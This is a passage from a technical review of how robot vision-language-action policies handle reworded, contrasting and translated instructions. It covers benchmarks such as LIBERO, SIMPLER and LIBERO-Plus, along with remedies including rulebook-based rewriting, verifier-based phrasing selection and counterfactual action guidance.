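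That gap is too large to be explained by chance, since with 72 attempts per phrasing the standard error of a difference is at most about 8 points. The 19-point loss from "dish" is less certain, because Watts and Cui tested many pairs without correcting for the number of tests. They also looked for large effects, so the table shows extreme cases of sensitivity to wording rather than typical ones.

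#### Does the pattern look like memorized wording?

Some aspects of wording still matter. A capital letter doesn't change what "Pepsi" means, but it changes the tokens, the pieces of text the model processes. The yellow plate example also suggests that wording matters, since a true detail about a familiar object should not harm a policy that follows meaning.

Other results don't fit so well. "Pepsi" worked much better than "soda", even though it never appeared in the robot's training instructions. If the policy had only learned a longer list of phrasings, "Pepsi" should have had no advantage, so some of the vision-language model's knowledge of the word must be reaching the robot's movements. Naming a color also tended to help when the noun was unfamiliar, as with the keyboard. That makes sense, because "black" would help a person who didn't know what a keyboard was.

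### The best phrasing for each task

To estimate how much success depends on wording alone, Watts and Cui searched for each task's best instruction. If S<sub>t</sub>(ℓ) is the policy's success rate on task t under instruction ℓ, ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the canonical instruction and L<sub>t</sub> is the set of phrasings that keep the same goal, the quantity they wanted was

$$\max_{\ell\in L_t} S_t(\ell)-S_t(\ell_t)$$

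A vision-language model wrote 16 phrasings, and the researchers scored each one over 36 attempts. The model then wrote 16 more based on those scores, and did this once more. The researchers reran the best phrasing on all 24 layouts. The gain was the same on the six layouts they had left out of the search, so the phrasing hadn't won just by luck.

They did this for 12 tasks set aside for testing. Five were familiar, meaning that every noun in the canonical instruction appears in the training instructions, and seven were unfamiliar. Success was 21 points higher on the familiar tasks. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points.

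Watts and Cui conclude that much of the apparent failure to generalize comes from phrasing. That seems right for these tasks, but partly because of how the paper defines "unfamiliar". A task counts as unfamiliar because of a noun, so the search can often fix the problem by finding a better noun. Rephrasing might not help with tasks that need a new kind of movement.

If the search finds a phrasing under which a robot succeeds, the robot has the motor skill, so its failures under other phrasings must have another cause. Those failures don't show that the robot was competently pursuing a different goal. According to Fang and colleagues, SIMPLER's original scenes contain only the objects that the task needs. With one thing to pick up and one place to put it, the robot has hardly any other goal to pursue. In these scenes, the wrong words seem to disrupt the execution of a task that the scene already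 makes obvious.

### Results for π0.5

Watts and Cui also tested π0.5 on LIBERO, but they don't describe that policy as trained on paraphrases, so these results need to be considered separately. It had trained on every LIBERO suite except LIBERO-90. Changing a single word had even larger effects on this policy. It turned on the stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

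In one task, the policy succeeded every time when told to "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". The second wording is a training instruction in LIBERO-Goal, so it may have triggered the movement that fits that suite's scene, though this is only a guess.

Wording mattered mainly on tasks from the training suites, where deliberately convoluted phrasing lowered success from 97% to 47%. On tasks from LIBERO-90, success rates were indistinguishable across canonical instructions (52%), natural rewordings (50%) and convoluted ones (48%).

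The search for single-word effects showed the same split between trained and untrained tasks. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of phrasings and counted a difference if it was significant at the 5% level and at least 18 points. On trained tasks, 44% of pairs met both criteria, compared with 5% on untrained tasks, which is about what chance would produce if wording made no difference. The 18-point minimum makes false positives a little rarer than 5%, so a few of the effects on untrained tasks may be real, but the evidence for them is too weak to support an argument.

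These results suggest that the policy uses language only where training taught it to. But it can't be ignoring the instructions altogether on the untrained tasks, because the best phrasing raised success on them from 52% to 66%.

### Rewriting the request before the robot moves

Their remedy leaves the policy alone and changes what it gets to read. It has three stages.

#### Scoring phrasings

The researchers first collected evidence about which wordings work. For each task outside the test set, Gemini wrote seven natural rephrasings and two convoluted ones, and the researchers added all the phrasings from the earlier searches. For the eight of these tasks that exist in the simulator, they scored each phrasing by running the robot 36 times.

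Another 208 tasks exist only as recordings of a real arm. For these, they compared the policy's predicted gripper movement with the human operator's at 64 moments per phrasing. This is a rough substitute for measuring success. Where they could check it against actual success, the correlation was 0.54, so it accounts for less than a third of the variation in success. Altogether, they scored 5,453 pairs of task and phrasing.

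#### Distilling rules

Claude then read the scores and wrote 10 to 20 rules in plain English. One is never to replace "coke" with "cola", "soda" or just "can". Another is not to replace a common noun with a near-synonym, such as "plate" with "dish". A third is to change "onto" to "on" and "into" to "in".

They distilled separate rulebooks from different parts of the evidence, repeating each distillation three times. The best came from the eight simulated tasks. Those that used phrasings from the robot's own training tasks did worse, possibly because the scores were rough.

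#### Rewriting

When a request arrives, Gemini uses an image of the scene to generate reasoning about what the person wants. A second model receives the request, that reasoning and the rulebook, but not the image, and rewrites the request once. The policy uses the new sentence for the whole episode. Rewriting takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, and adds no time to each movement.

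#### How much it helped

The test used 12 tasks that had not been used to develop the rules. Gemini wrote 72 convoluted requests and 186 natural ones, and acquaintances of the researchers, aged 11 to 85, wrote the other 363. They watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do it. They never saw the canonical instruction, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in.

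For request ℓ<sub>i</sub>, write f(ℓ<sub>i</sub>) for the rewritten version. The relative gain over n requests is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[S(f(\ell_i))-S(\ell_i)\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(\ell_i)}$$

Watts and Cui also compared the rules with a generic rewrite, in which the same model rewords the request without the rulebook. The first row of the table gives success rates and the other rows give relative gains from the best type of rulebook, all in per cent.

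| | Convoluted requests | People's requests | Gemini's natural requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with no rewriting | 24.5 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Gain over no rewriting, Claude | 26.0 | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| Gain over no rewriting, Gemini | 26.5 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| Gain over no rewriting, Qwen | 24.4 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Gain over generic rewriting, Claude | 26.6 | 11.2 | 4.7 |
| Gain over generic rewriting, Gemini | 29.1 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
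| Gain over generic rewriting, Qwen | 23.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Because the base success rates were low, the relative gains of 16 to 27% amount to between 4 and 6.5 percentage points. The robot still failed about 70% of the time, and the rewritten requests did worse than the canonical instructions, which reached 36.1% with no rewriting. The 36.1% figure is noisy because it uses only one sentence per task.

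On convoluted requests, all of the gain came from the rules, and generic rewriting didn't help. On natural requests, about half of the gain or more came just from having a language model reword the sentence. Qwen, a small model with 9 billion parameters that runs locally, did about as well as Claude and Gemini.

The p-values below 0.0001 for the 363 human requests come from tests that treat each request as independent. But the requests cover only 12 tasks, and the gains were concentrated on the seven unfamiliar ones, so the evidence that the rules would help on other new tasks is weaker than the p-values suggest.

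Three rulebooks distilled from the same evidence also differed by a median of 3 points in success. That is about half the size of a typical gain, though Watts and Cui call it small relative to the gains. Someone who distills a single rulebook could do noticeably better or worse than the averages in the table.

They repeated the procedure with π0.5 on 20 LIBERO tasks chosen in advance. Success rose from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks from the training suites and did not change on the others. Much of the improvement came from very specific fixes. For example, replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on the roughly nine requests (out of 200) that used those words. Rules that only had to help on average improved success, but a rulebook whose rules had to hold for every task did not.

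### Choosing among phrasings while the robot moves

CoVer, the method of Kwok and colleagues, uses several phrasings of an instruction instead of one. A separate model, the verifier, judges the actions, whereas Li and colleagues tried combining paraphrases without such a model.

The procedure starts before the robot moves, when GPT-4o looks at the scene and writes eight rephrasings of the request. The policy then proposes five short sequences of movements for each, 40 in all. The verifier gives each one a score s<sub>k,j</sub> for how well sequence j under phrasing k fits the person's original request. CoVer picks the phrasing with the highest average and then the best sequence under that phrasing:

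$$k^*=\arg\max_k \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}s_{k,j},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j s_{k^*,j}$$

The robot executes that sequence and the process repeats with 40 new proposals.

The verifier learned much as DIAL's labeler did, except that it matches movements to an image and instruction together. It trained on BridgeData V2 recordings, with 16 synthetic instructions for each original. When it had to tell the demonstrator's movement from a random one, about a quarter of the movements it accepted were wrong, and it rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

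#### CoVer's own results

Kwok and colleagues tested CoVer in SIMPLER on seven tasks, using instructions that a program generated to be difficult for robots. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Four familiar tasks | Three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| Plain π0 with one random rephrasing | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| Paraphrase-trained π0 | 44.0 | 48.7 |
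| Plain π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Paraphrase-trained π0 with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

By these figures, CoVer beats paraphrase training by 13.0 points on familiar tasks and 12.3 on unfamiliar ones. The 22-point gain in the paper's abstract comes from adding CoVer to the paraphrase-trained policy. On a real robot arm, the gain averaged 45 points over two tasks. With π0.5 on another simulated benchmark, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

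Kwok and colleagues also argue that training a verifier takes roughly a quarter of the computation they estimate for paraphrase training. Their estimate assumes that 16 times as many instructions require 16 times as much training. That assumption may be far too pessimistic, since Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 extra steps to repair OpenVLA.

Choosing a rephrasing at random worked about as well as the original request on average, but it cut success on block stacking from 17% to 1%. Rephrasings written without the image were often worse. For the zucchini task, a text-only model produced "the vegetable", which could also mean the carrot beside it.

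#### A much worse result on other tasks

Watts and Cui ran CoVer with the paraphrase-trained π0 on their own 12 tasks. It did worse than making no changes at all.

| Requests | No rewriting | Generic rewriting, once | CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted | 24.5 | 24.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemini's natural requests | 26.0 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| Canonical instructions | 36.1 | 30.5 | 26.4 |

This is hard to reconcile with the previous table, where CoVer added 21.5 and 13.3 points to the same paraphrase-trained policy. Kwok and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the robot completes the task at any moment, while Watts and Cui look at the final state. Watts and Cui reached the same conclusions when they recalculated their results using Kwok and colleagues' rule.

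The difference in tasks seems a better explanation. Seven tasks is a small sample when one word can change success by 61 points, and the 12 tasks test the verifier on more objects and far more phrasings. The verifier scores movements against the original request, so it has to understand that request itself, and it was trained on the same recordings as the policy.

It's also possible that the verifier was not working as intended. Watts and Cui reproduced CoVer's published baseline with the verifier switched off, which checks the simulator and the policy but not the verifier. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. An independent run of CoVer on both sets of tasks would settle the question.

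### What the rules reveal about the policy

Rules from eight tasks helped π0 on 12 others. If paraphrase training had made π0 follow meaning, replacing an instruction with an equivalent one would not help. A rule such as "coke stays coke" is useful only if the policy responds differently to "coke" and "cola", so the rulebook is a readable list of words that still affect what π0 does.

Some rulebook entries hold for both π0 and π0.5, such as "plate" working better than "dish," but adding a color could help π0 and never helped π0.5. A rulebook is therefore probably specific to one trained policy, and the policy's owners would have to distill it again after further training.

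The rewriting also moves interpretation out of the policy. If someone asks for "the fizzy drink", a language model infers that they mean the can of coke and passes "coke" to the policy. The combined system may well follow meaning better than the policy did alone, but the policy itself has learned nothing and, without the rewriting, would fail on "cola" as often as before. If the language model misinterprets a request, the policy cannot detect the error because it never receives the original sentence.

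Rules like these can also erase differences that matter. If a table holds both a dish and a plate, a rewriter that always writes "plate" will send the robot to the plate even when the user wants the dish. This problem can hardly appear in SIMPLER's sparse scenes. It would appear on a cluttered real table, but Watts and Cui have not tried the method on a real robot.

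## Can a policy pass paraphrase tests by ignoring the instruction, and do contrasting instructions prevent it?

A policy that chooses its movements from the camera image alone ignores the instruction, so rewording the instruction doesn't affect it. If each scene allows only one trained task, such a policy passes every paraphrase test. Testing with contrasting instructions, which ask for different actions in the same scene, exposes such a policy, and training on them forces a policy to use the words. But policies trained this way still perform familiar tasks when asked for new ones, and many fail when an object gets a new name.

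Li and colleagues' paraphrase training didn't change how much OpenVLA relied on its instruction, but this doesn't settle the question, because OpenVLA already relied on the instruction almost completely.

### Bits per scene

Information theory measures in bits how much one thing narrows down another. Picking out one of two equally likely tasks takes one bit, and one of four takes two. Let v be what the camera shows, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated movement. Once the policy has the image, the instruction adds this much information about the movement:

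$$I(\ell;a\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid a,v)$$

Given the image, the instruction and the robot's movement share H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) of information, where H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction after seeing the image and H(ℓ|a,v) is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the movement. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that this information can never exceed H(ℓ|v). Robot data usually comes from repeating one task in one scene, so the image nearly determines the instruction, which can then add almost no information.

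Paraphrases raise H(ℓ|v) but not the information. The table assumes that all tasks and phrasings are equally likely and that each task needs its own movement.

| Tasks in the scene | Phrasings per task | H(ℓ\|v), in bits | H(ℓ\|a,v), in bits | Information about the movement, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 70 | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
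| 4 | 7 | 4.81 | 2.81 | 2 |

If a scene has only one task, seventy phrasings make the wording harder to predict, but they all call for the same movement, so the instruction gives the policy no information about what to do. With four equally likely tasks, the instruction supplies two bits of information about which task to do, however it is worded. LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so its instructions supply about 3.3 bits. These figures measure how much information a policy could get from its instruction, and experiments are needed to show whether it uses that information.

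### Robots without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained policies on images alone, without instructions. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a household simulator, the image-only policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the same design with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time.

In a related test, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *When Vision Overrides Language*) took released policies trained with instructions and gave them none at test time. (This is a different team from the Fang and colleagues who built INT-ACT.) The table gives success rates in per cent on the four LIBERO suites.

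| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' policy | Normal | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Lian and colleagues' policy | None in training or testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
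| π0.5 | None in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

The 10% on LIBERO-Goal is what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other three suites, Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions comes within eight points of the normal one. π0 depended much more on instructions and averaged 18.5% without them, though part of its drop may be due to the blank instruction being unfamiliar. Success without an instruction is safer evidence than failure, because it shows that the robot didn't need one.

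Lian and colleagues also trained policies on more varied real-robot recordings from BridgeData V2 and Fractal, the dataset used to train RT-1. The policy trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy trained with them. They describe these losses as comparable, but 0.13 is over 60% higher, so the instructions probably did help the policy fit those recordings.

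### Falling back on the trained task

A policy that ignores its instruction should keep doing the task it was trained on when asked to do a different one. Fang, Feng and colleagues tested this with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Each task is physically possible, but the policies had little or no training on it in that scene. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the request, and whether it completed the scene's original training task instead.

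| Policy | Touched the requested object (%) | Completed the request (%) | Completed the original task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

This is better evidence of goal misgeneralization than the stray hand paths in LIBERO-Para, because in most attempts π0.5 competently carried out a different task from the one it was asked to do.

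The robot could still have failed to do what was asked because it lacked the skill. To check, Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the original task's object from some of the scenes and kept the new instructions. π0.5's success on the requested tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. So π0.5 could do many of these tasks but failed them because a more familiar object was on the table, while OpenVLA-OFT mostly couldn't do them with or without that object.

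*LangGap* (2026) reports a similar drop for π0.5 on 59 altered versions of LIBERO tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Success was 93.8% on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the altered ones. Among the altered tasks, success was 31.7% when the request changed what to do with a drawer, 29.3% when it named a different object, and 11.0% when it described a position differently. When only the destination changed, the robot failed all 260 attempts. A robot that can put a bowl in one place should manage another at least occasionally, so this looks more like a habit than a missing skill, though success rates alone can't separate the two.

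### A robot that seemed to understand Greek

In *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026) tried to add Greek to a robot policy and spent most of the study checking whether they had succeeded.

The study used Cosmos3, an open set of robot-learning models, in a version whose text component is a multilingual vision-language model. A language model rephrased the English instructions in Greek, and nobody recorded new demonstrations. Each training example used the English or the Greek instruction with equal probability. The text component stayed frozen, so training changed only the modules that produce actions.

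On LIBERO-Long, where each scene has one trained task, the robot succeeded 87.8% of the time with English instructions and 84.6% with Greek. These similar scores don't show that it understood both languages, because when given the wrong instruction, it still completed the original task 83.4% of the time in English and 82.6% in Greek. On LIBERO-Goal, a policy trained with the same recipe succeeded 13.6% of the time in Greek, close to chance.

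The training recipe caused part of the problem. The researchers had started the policy from a video-generating model that they first trained on Greek captions, and dropping that step improved results in both languages. The table gives success rates in per cent on LIBERO-Goal.

| Training on LIBERO-Goal | English | Greek, first run | Greek, two later runs | Wrong Greek instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
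| Both languages, started from the video model | 79.2 | 13.6 | Not run | 9.4 |
| Both languages | 96.4 | 48.6 | 80.2 and 55.2 | 4.4 |
| English only | 98.2 | 9.0 | 9.2 and 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Greek only | 10.0 | 20.4 | 66.6 and 23.8 | 2.2 |
| Both, with seven Greek phrasings per task | 92.8 | 52.0 | 64.8 and 84.8 | 3.0 |

The English-only row is the most relevant to transfer. That policy's text component had learned Greek before robot training, but that knowledge had no effect on the robot's movements. Unfreezing the text component so it could adapt made performance worse in both languages.

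The later runs repeat the same recipe with a different random seed. Between runs of the two-language policy, success on Greek instructions varied by up to 31.6 points and success on English instructions by one, so a single run is weak evidence of how well the policy handles Greek. Training loss doesn't predict Greek success either, since it varied by 1.4% across six policies whose Greek success ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%.

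#### What the robot did when it failed

Kirouane and colleagues checked which of the ten tasks one policy had completed at the end of each attempt. When the robot failed with English instructions, it never completed a different task. When it failed with Greek instructions, it completed a different task 82% of the time, usually by putting the bowl on top of the cabinet. In Greek, it succeeded in 94% of attempts when asked to put the bowl there, but failed all 50 when asked to put the wine bottle there. The robot had the skills for every task, since it could do all ten in English. This is one policy from one run, but LIBERO-CF's scenes produced the same pattern in English.

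#### Ninety tasks

The test was repeated on LIBERO-90, which has 90 tasks spread over 20 scenes. A policy that ignores the instruction and always does the same task in each scene would succeed on 20 of the 90 tasks, or 22%. Averaged over three runs, the two-language policy scored 62.5% in English, 27.4% in Greek and 20.5% under wrong Greek instructions. The 6.9-point gap between correct and wrong Greek instructions is small, but it barely changed between runs. A policy trained only on Greek never scored more than 2.7 points higher with correct instructions than with wrong ones.

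They also translated the instructions of DROID, a collection of over 50,000 real-robot recordings. They had no robot arm to test on, so they compared the policy's predicted movements with the recorded ones. A correct English instruction lowered the error by about 2% relative to an unrelated one, and a Greek instruction didn't lower it measurably. That policy had completed only a twentieth of its planned training, so the result is weak evidence.

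#### Seven phrasings per task

One language model wrote all the Greek used in training. To test how much the policies depended on its wording, Kirouane and colleagues had a second model write new Greek versions of the ten LIBERO-Goal commands. For example, the training glossary translated "stove" with a word that also means "kitchen", while the second model used the ordinary word for a hob ring. Policies trained on one Greek phrasing per task lost 30.8, 24.8 and 14.4 points on the new sentences in their three runs.

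They then trained policies on seven Greek phrasings per task, keeping the share of Greek examples the same. The losses shrank to 12.4, 11.2 and 13.4 points, while performance in English fell by 3.6 points. Every loss in the second group is smaller than every loss in the first, which is the clearest result possible with three runs per group.

Training on more phrasings therefore helped on a suite where the policy needed the instruction to succeed. It couldn't have improved the policy's use of instructions on LIBERO-Long, where the policy succeeded almost as often when given another task's instruction.

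### What LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO measured

Two October 2025 extensions of LIBERO, which researchers often cite as proof that VLAs ignore language, support that claim less clearly than their abstracts suggest.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied LIBERO's tasks in seven ways, including the wording of the instructions, and tested ten policies. Some rewordings were elaborate, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. They describe the policies as largely insensitive to language, but rewording lowered success rates by an average of 25.3 percentage points, the second smallest of the seven losses. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6.

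The follow-up tests give better evidence that a policy can ignore its instruction, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Object, its success rate hardly changed when the instruction was blank. When the instruction named a different grocery item in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the robot usually fetched the original item. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

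They report that, without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT got much worse only on LIBERO-Long, which is hard to believe. Fang, Feng and colleagues found that it kept 85.0% on LIBERO-Long but fell to 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests with wrong instructions.

The final benchmark has 1,537 reworded tasks, and only 410 come from LIBERO-Goal. If Lian and colleagues' policy that gets no instruction kept its success rates on these tasks, it would score about 70% on the language part of LIBERO-Plus. The true figure might be a little lower, because Fei and colleagues left out tasks that nearly every policy solved. OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5% and π0 58.8%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% for a newer policy, ABot-M0, which is about 14 points above the estimate for the policy with no instruction. It rightly warns that the benchmark doesn't demonstrate understanding of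 all variations in language.

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 generated recordings that varied the cameras, lighting, wording and other conditions. Its score rose by 37.2 points under new camera positions and by 4.8 points on reworded instructions (from 81.0% to 85.8%). Because so much of the rewording test can be solved from the camera images alone, the smaller gain can't show whether the policy got better at understanding instructions.

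#### Conflicting accounts of LIBERO-PRO

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced an instruction with random letters and saw the robot make nearly the same movement as before. Their examples don't show how often this happens.

Their paper contradicts itself on paraphrases. The introduction says that the policies show "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing", while the results describe an apparent stability that comes from overfitting. The numbers, which *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reproduces, support stability. OpenVLA averages 97.0% on the original tasks, 97.3% on paraphrased ones and 0.0% when the task itself changes.

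*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) later reported a fault in the benchmark's released code. The program took each instruction from the name of the task file, which still held the original wording, so the robot never received the paraphrase. When the task changed, the robot received the old request, but the program scored it on the new one. *RageVLA* (2026) describes the same fault, and the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged it.

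If the published figures came from that code, 97.3% is a second measurement of the original tasks. That seems likely. The rewordings in LIBERO-PRO are mild, such as "grab" for "pick up", according to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), but OpenVLA lost 14.8 points to simple synonyms in Li and colleagues' tests, so it would be strange for it to lose nothing on LIBERO-PRO.

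The finding about changed tasks is better supported. With the correct instructions, π0.5 scored 11.0% on the changed LIBERO-Object tasks. A scripted program given the same instructions and the location of everything in the scene scored 90 out of 100, so the tasks were feasible and the instructions usable.

### Ways of adding contrast

#### A few extra recordings

The most direct remedy is to record other tasks in the same scene, and it takes few recordings. Fang, Feng and colleagues trained a real robot arm to pick up the middle of three identical cups in one scene and to stack a cup in another, using 20 recordings of each task. They then added none, one or two recordings of each of four contrasting tasks, which were picking up the left or right cup in the first scene and putting the cup on a plate or in a basket in the second. They tested each contrasting task ten times.

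| Recordings of each contrasting task | Information in the instruction (bits) | Successes out of 40, π0.5 | Successes out of 40, π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 22 | 30 |

The number of bits is calculated from the mix of recordings, assuming training samples them evenly. Three equally common tasks would give 1.58 bits. If there are 20 recordings of one task and one each of two others, a policy that always does the common task is right for 20 of the 22, so training does little to make it use the instruction.

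Two recordings per task raised the plain policy from 3 successes to 22. But a recording also teaches the movement, and most of the gain came on tasks where the movement was new. Successes rose from 3 out of 20 to 16 on the plate and basket tasks, and from 0 to 6 on the left and right cups, which need nearly the same grasp.

#### Counterfactual labels

Engineers would rather get contrasting instructions from recordings they already have. CAST (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with counterfactual labels. According to its title, these labels improve instruction following. Fang, Feng and colleagues class CAST as a kind of instruction augmentation.

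Any method of this kind needs a movement that matches the new label. If a recording shows the robot taking a can of coke, the label "take the sprite" is false, and training on the pair would teach the robot to bring coke to someone who wants sprite. The matching movement has to come from a person, a simulator or another policy, unless the recordings already contain the difference, as with the left and right cans that DIAL's labeler told apart.

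#### Guidance while the robot moves

Fang, Feng and colleagues' own remedy, which they call counterfactual action guidance, leaves the policy's training alone. At each step the program computes two movements, a<sub>c</sub> with the instruction and a<sub>u</sub> without it, and combines them:

$$a=a_u+\omega\,(a_c-a_u)$$

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary policy. A larger ω exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. Suppose that without an instruction the hand would move 4 centimeters left, toward a familiar cup, and with one it would move 2 centimeters right. The difference is 6 centimeters, so with ω = 1.5, the value they used for π0.5, the hand moves 5 centimeters right (−4 + 1.5 × 6).

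The prediction of how the robot would move without an instruction can come from the same policy given a blank instruction, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. The separate policy worked better. With it, π0.5 completed 21.7% of LIBERO-CF's requests, up from 13.2% without guidance, and touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts, up from 30.8%. On the real robot, the success rate rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

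Guidance reduces how often a policy does the original task more than it increases how often the policy does the requested one. With guidance, π0.5's completion of the original task fell 24.7 points, from 60.9% of attempts to 36.2%, but its success on the requested task rose by only 8.5 points. Guidance exaggerates the difference between a policy's actions with and without the instruction, so it has no effect if the policy moves the same way in both cases. This may be why OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with ω = 3.

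They also tried an alternative common in image generators, randomly omitting the instruction during training so that one network can predict movements both with and without it. On the suite of spatial requests, success fell from 24.4% to 3.7% because the omissions taught the policy to act without the instruction.

#### A different loss

Lian and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, LangForce, computes the action twice, from the image alone and from the image with the instruction, and adds a loss term that rewards actions from which a model could infer the instruction. On four simulated tasks from SIMPLER, it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a policy built on the same framework without the extra term.

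The quantity the method is meant to raise, averaged over the training data, is the same I(ℓ;a|v) as before. With strictly one task per scene, I(ℓ;a|v) is zero, and no loss can extract information that the recordings don't contain. The extra term can help only if some scenes already have several tasks, by making the policy pay more attention to those scenes. SIMPLER's sparse scenes are also a poor test of whether a policy uses the instruction. The 11-point gain is real, but it may not come from following instructions better.

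### Instructions about how to move

The contrasts so far concern which task to do. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied instructions about how to do a task, such as grasping a carrot by its green end. They tested three general VLAs and two designed to follow instructions better, InstructVLA and LangForce.

They collected failed attempts, had a vision-language model watch the video of each and write a correction of a sentence or two, and reran each attempt from the same starting position. In some reruns they added the correction to the instruction. In others they added its opposite, with directions and timing reversed, or kept the original instruction and changed only the random seed. The table gives the percentage of failed attempts that succeeded on the rerun.

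| Policies | Failed attempts | New seed, no correction | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| InstructVLA and LangForce | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Retrying without advice worked better than retrying with it, but that comparison isn't quite fair because the attempts with advice reused the seed that had already failed. Comparing correct advice with reversed advice is a cleaner test. For the general VLAs, whether the advice was correct or reversed made almost no difference. For the two specialized policies, correct advice turned about 20 failed attempts into successes and reversed advice about 10. This suggests they used the advice a little, though the difference isn't significant for either policy alone. When another model gave advice throughout the task, success fell by 12.9 points for the general VLAs and 17.0 points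 for the specialized policies.

Park and colleagues suspect the training data is at fault, applying the bits-per-scene argument within a single recording. One sentence covers the whole episode while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts, so the words never vary with the movement. The team relabelled each segment of the existing recordings with a description of what the arm was doing. After training on these labels, the robot moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of evaluated attempts. A control with the same amount of training on the original instructions did so in about 53%, where chance is 50%.

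That is a large effect from relabelling alone, but success on the tasks didn't rise consistently. They also built tasks that the robot can complete only by following an instruction about manner, such as taking a particular route around a transparent barrier. None of the policies, including those trained on the new labels, did these reliably.

### New words

Unlike paraphrases, recordings with contrasting instructions in the same scene penalize a policy that ignores them, but only for the requests in those recordings. In a scene with four tasks, one distinctive word per task provides the two bits needed to identify the task, even if the policy doesn't know what the word means.

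Training on contrasting tasks does not guarantee that a policy can handle new wordings. In LIBERO-Para, all seven configurations had trained on LIBERO-Goal's contrasting tasks, but they still failed often when instructions used new names for objects.

Kirouane and colleagues found evidence to the contrary when they replaced the names of objects or surfaces in seven of the ten English commands with everyday synonyms ("hob" for "stove", "cupboard" for "cabinet", "shelf" for "rack"). Their two-language policy lost only 2.6, 2.2 and 9.4 points in its three runs, even though it had trained on a single English phrasing per task. The test used only ten sentences, compared with thousands in LIBERO-Para, and the synonyms were easy. Still, this contrast-trained policy, which has a strong, frozen language component, handled them with little loss, while LIBERO-Para's frozen version of π0.5 did worse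 than the fully trained one. Nobody has tested the two policies on the same sentences.

In Fang, Feng and colleagues' real-robot tests, π0.5 succeeded in five of ten attempts with a cube and six of ten with a basketball, though it had trained on neither object in that scene. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot went for the cup it had trained on. The policy could apparently link the word "cube" to the object but fell back on its trained behavior, which suggests that some failures on new words come from too little contrast between training instructions. LIBERO-CF's tasks with unfamiliar objects were much harder, and π0.5 completed only 10.3% of them even with guidance.

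## Does training on web data carry word meaning into the robot's actions?

Many developers keep training their policy on web images and text while it learns from demonstrations, hoping that it will act on words it has met only online, such as "hob". This web co-training helps robots with objects that were missing from their demonstrations. Its effect on reworded instructions is much less clear, because the studies that reworded instructions didn't isolate the effect of the web data. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that did no web co-training of its own. It suggests that the policy retains much of the words' meaning but that the part producing the movements mishandles it.

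### What a mixed batch teaches

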